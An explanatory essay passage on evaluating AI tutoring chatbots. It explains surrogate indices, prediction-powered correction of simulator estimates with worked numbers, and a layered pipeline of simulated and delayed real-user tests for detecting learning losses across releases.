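In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang suggest combining many early measures, since several are more likely to capture the whole effect than one alone. The developer first fits a model that predicts later test scores from early measures, using past users who have both. The developer then runs a short randomised trial of the new version, uses the model to predict each person's later score, and compares the average predictions between groups. Athey and colleagues tried this on a job-training programme in California and found that a year and a half of employment records would have been enough to estimate its effect on employment over nine years.

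The method works only if the combined measures meet Prentice's demanding condition and early measures predict later scores in the same way for past and new users. Suppose that among past users, each extra correct practice answer was associated with a score 0.02 SD higher a month later. If a new version raises the number of correct answers by five, the index predicts a gain of 0.1 SD. But if the new version only asked easier questions, the real gain could be zero, and the short trial would not reveal the mistake.

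A developer can check a surrogate by testing whether, across many past versions, those that improved the surrogate also improved the later outcome. Meta's researchers did something similar for hearts with ten versions of their chatbot. Doing this for learning, with ten versions and 1,568 people per version, would cost about $314,000 for one hour of each person's time. Bringing them back a month later would add to that cost.

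### Correcting predictions with real tests

Developers can also use easily produced predictions without fully trusting them, by measuring their error on a small sample and subtracting it. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a general version of this method in 2023, called *prediction-powered inference*.

Suppose a simulator reads 10,000 real conversations and predicts an average learning gain of 0.60. For a random 400 of the people in those conversations, the developer also has real tests, and on these the simulator's predictions are 0.08 too high on average. The corrected estimate is

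0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52

The real tests remove the average error, and the large sample reduces the noise. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between samples, is approximately

√(variance of predictions / 10,000 + variance of prediction errors / 400)

If the standard deviation is 0.35 for real gains, 0.25 for predictions and 0.20 for prediction errors, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.010 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.54. The 400 tests alone would have given a standard error of 0.0175. Matching the combined estimate's precision without the simulator would have taken about 1,150 tests, so the simulator saved about 750 hours of people's time.

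That saving depends on a good simulator. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.83 between predicted and real gains for individuals. If the correlation were 0.3, the prediction errors would vary more than the gains, and the corrected estimate would be slightly noisier than one based on the tests alone. A later refinement avoids this by giving weak predictions less weight, but at a correlation of 0.3 it would save only about 9% of the tests.

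The correction also has to be calculated separately for each version. Suppose the simulator predicts a gain of 0.60 for version A and 0.63 for version B, but overshoots by 0.08 for A and 0.12 for B. The corrected gains are 0.52 and 0.51, so B is no better than A. A developer that measured the error only on A and applied it to both would still pick B.

The 400 people tested must resemble the other 9,600. If only keen learners agree to a test, the correction removes the simulator's error for keen learners but may not for everyone else. If the tests take place immediately after the chat, the estimate will be accurate only for immediate learning, even if the developer wants to know what people remember later.

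### A layered pipeline

A developer could use the cheap measures for most evaluations and the expensive ones to check the results. Training would use automated tests for work that a program can grade, user ratings for tone and style, and simulated learners for tutoring, with penalties for giving away answers. The developer would then run each candidate version through thousands of conversations with simulated users and have a different model grade them. At about 9 cents each, 10,000 conversations would cost about $900.

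Before release, the developer would test the best candidate and the current version with real people. With 400 one-hour tests of each, a comparison costs $16,000, and the simulator's predictions can make it more precise if they are good enough. After release, a random sample of users who had agreed to be tested would take a test on new problems some weeks later. The developer would use the results to update the correction and the surrogate index, and would keep the test questions out of training.

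The pipeline would test learning only for users who are trying to learn, and beliefs only for users who have a decision to make. To tell the two groups apart, the developer would have to ask some users what they wanted.

Testing each release against the previous one could still miss small losses. Suppose each of ten successive releases lowers learning by 0.05 standard deviations (SD). A test with 400 people per version can reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 SD or more, so most or all of the ten would pass, although together they lower learning by 0.5 SD. Also comparing each new version with one from a year earlier would make such a decline much easier to see.

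The least reliable step is predicting what people remember weeks later from the scores used in training. The developer can estimate how well the scores predict memory only from versions that people have already used, and further training on the scores can make them less predictive. A simulator that overshot by 0.08 on the old version may overshoot by 0.20 on the new one. Fresh tests before release would catch much of that error if it shows up in immediate learning. If the new version's users learn as much on the day but forget it sooner, the developer will find out only from the delayed tests, after millions of people have used it.
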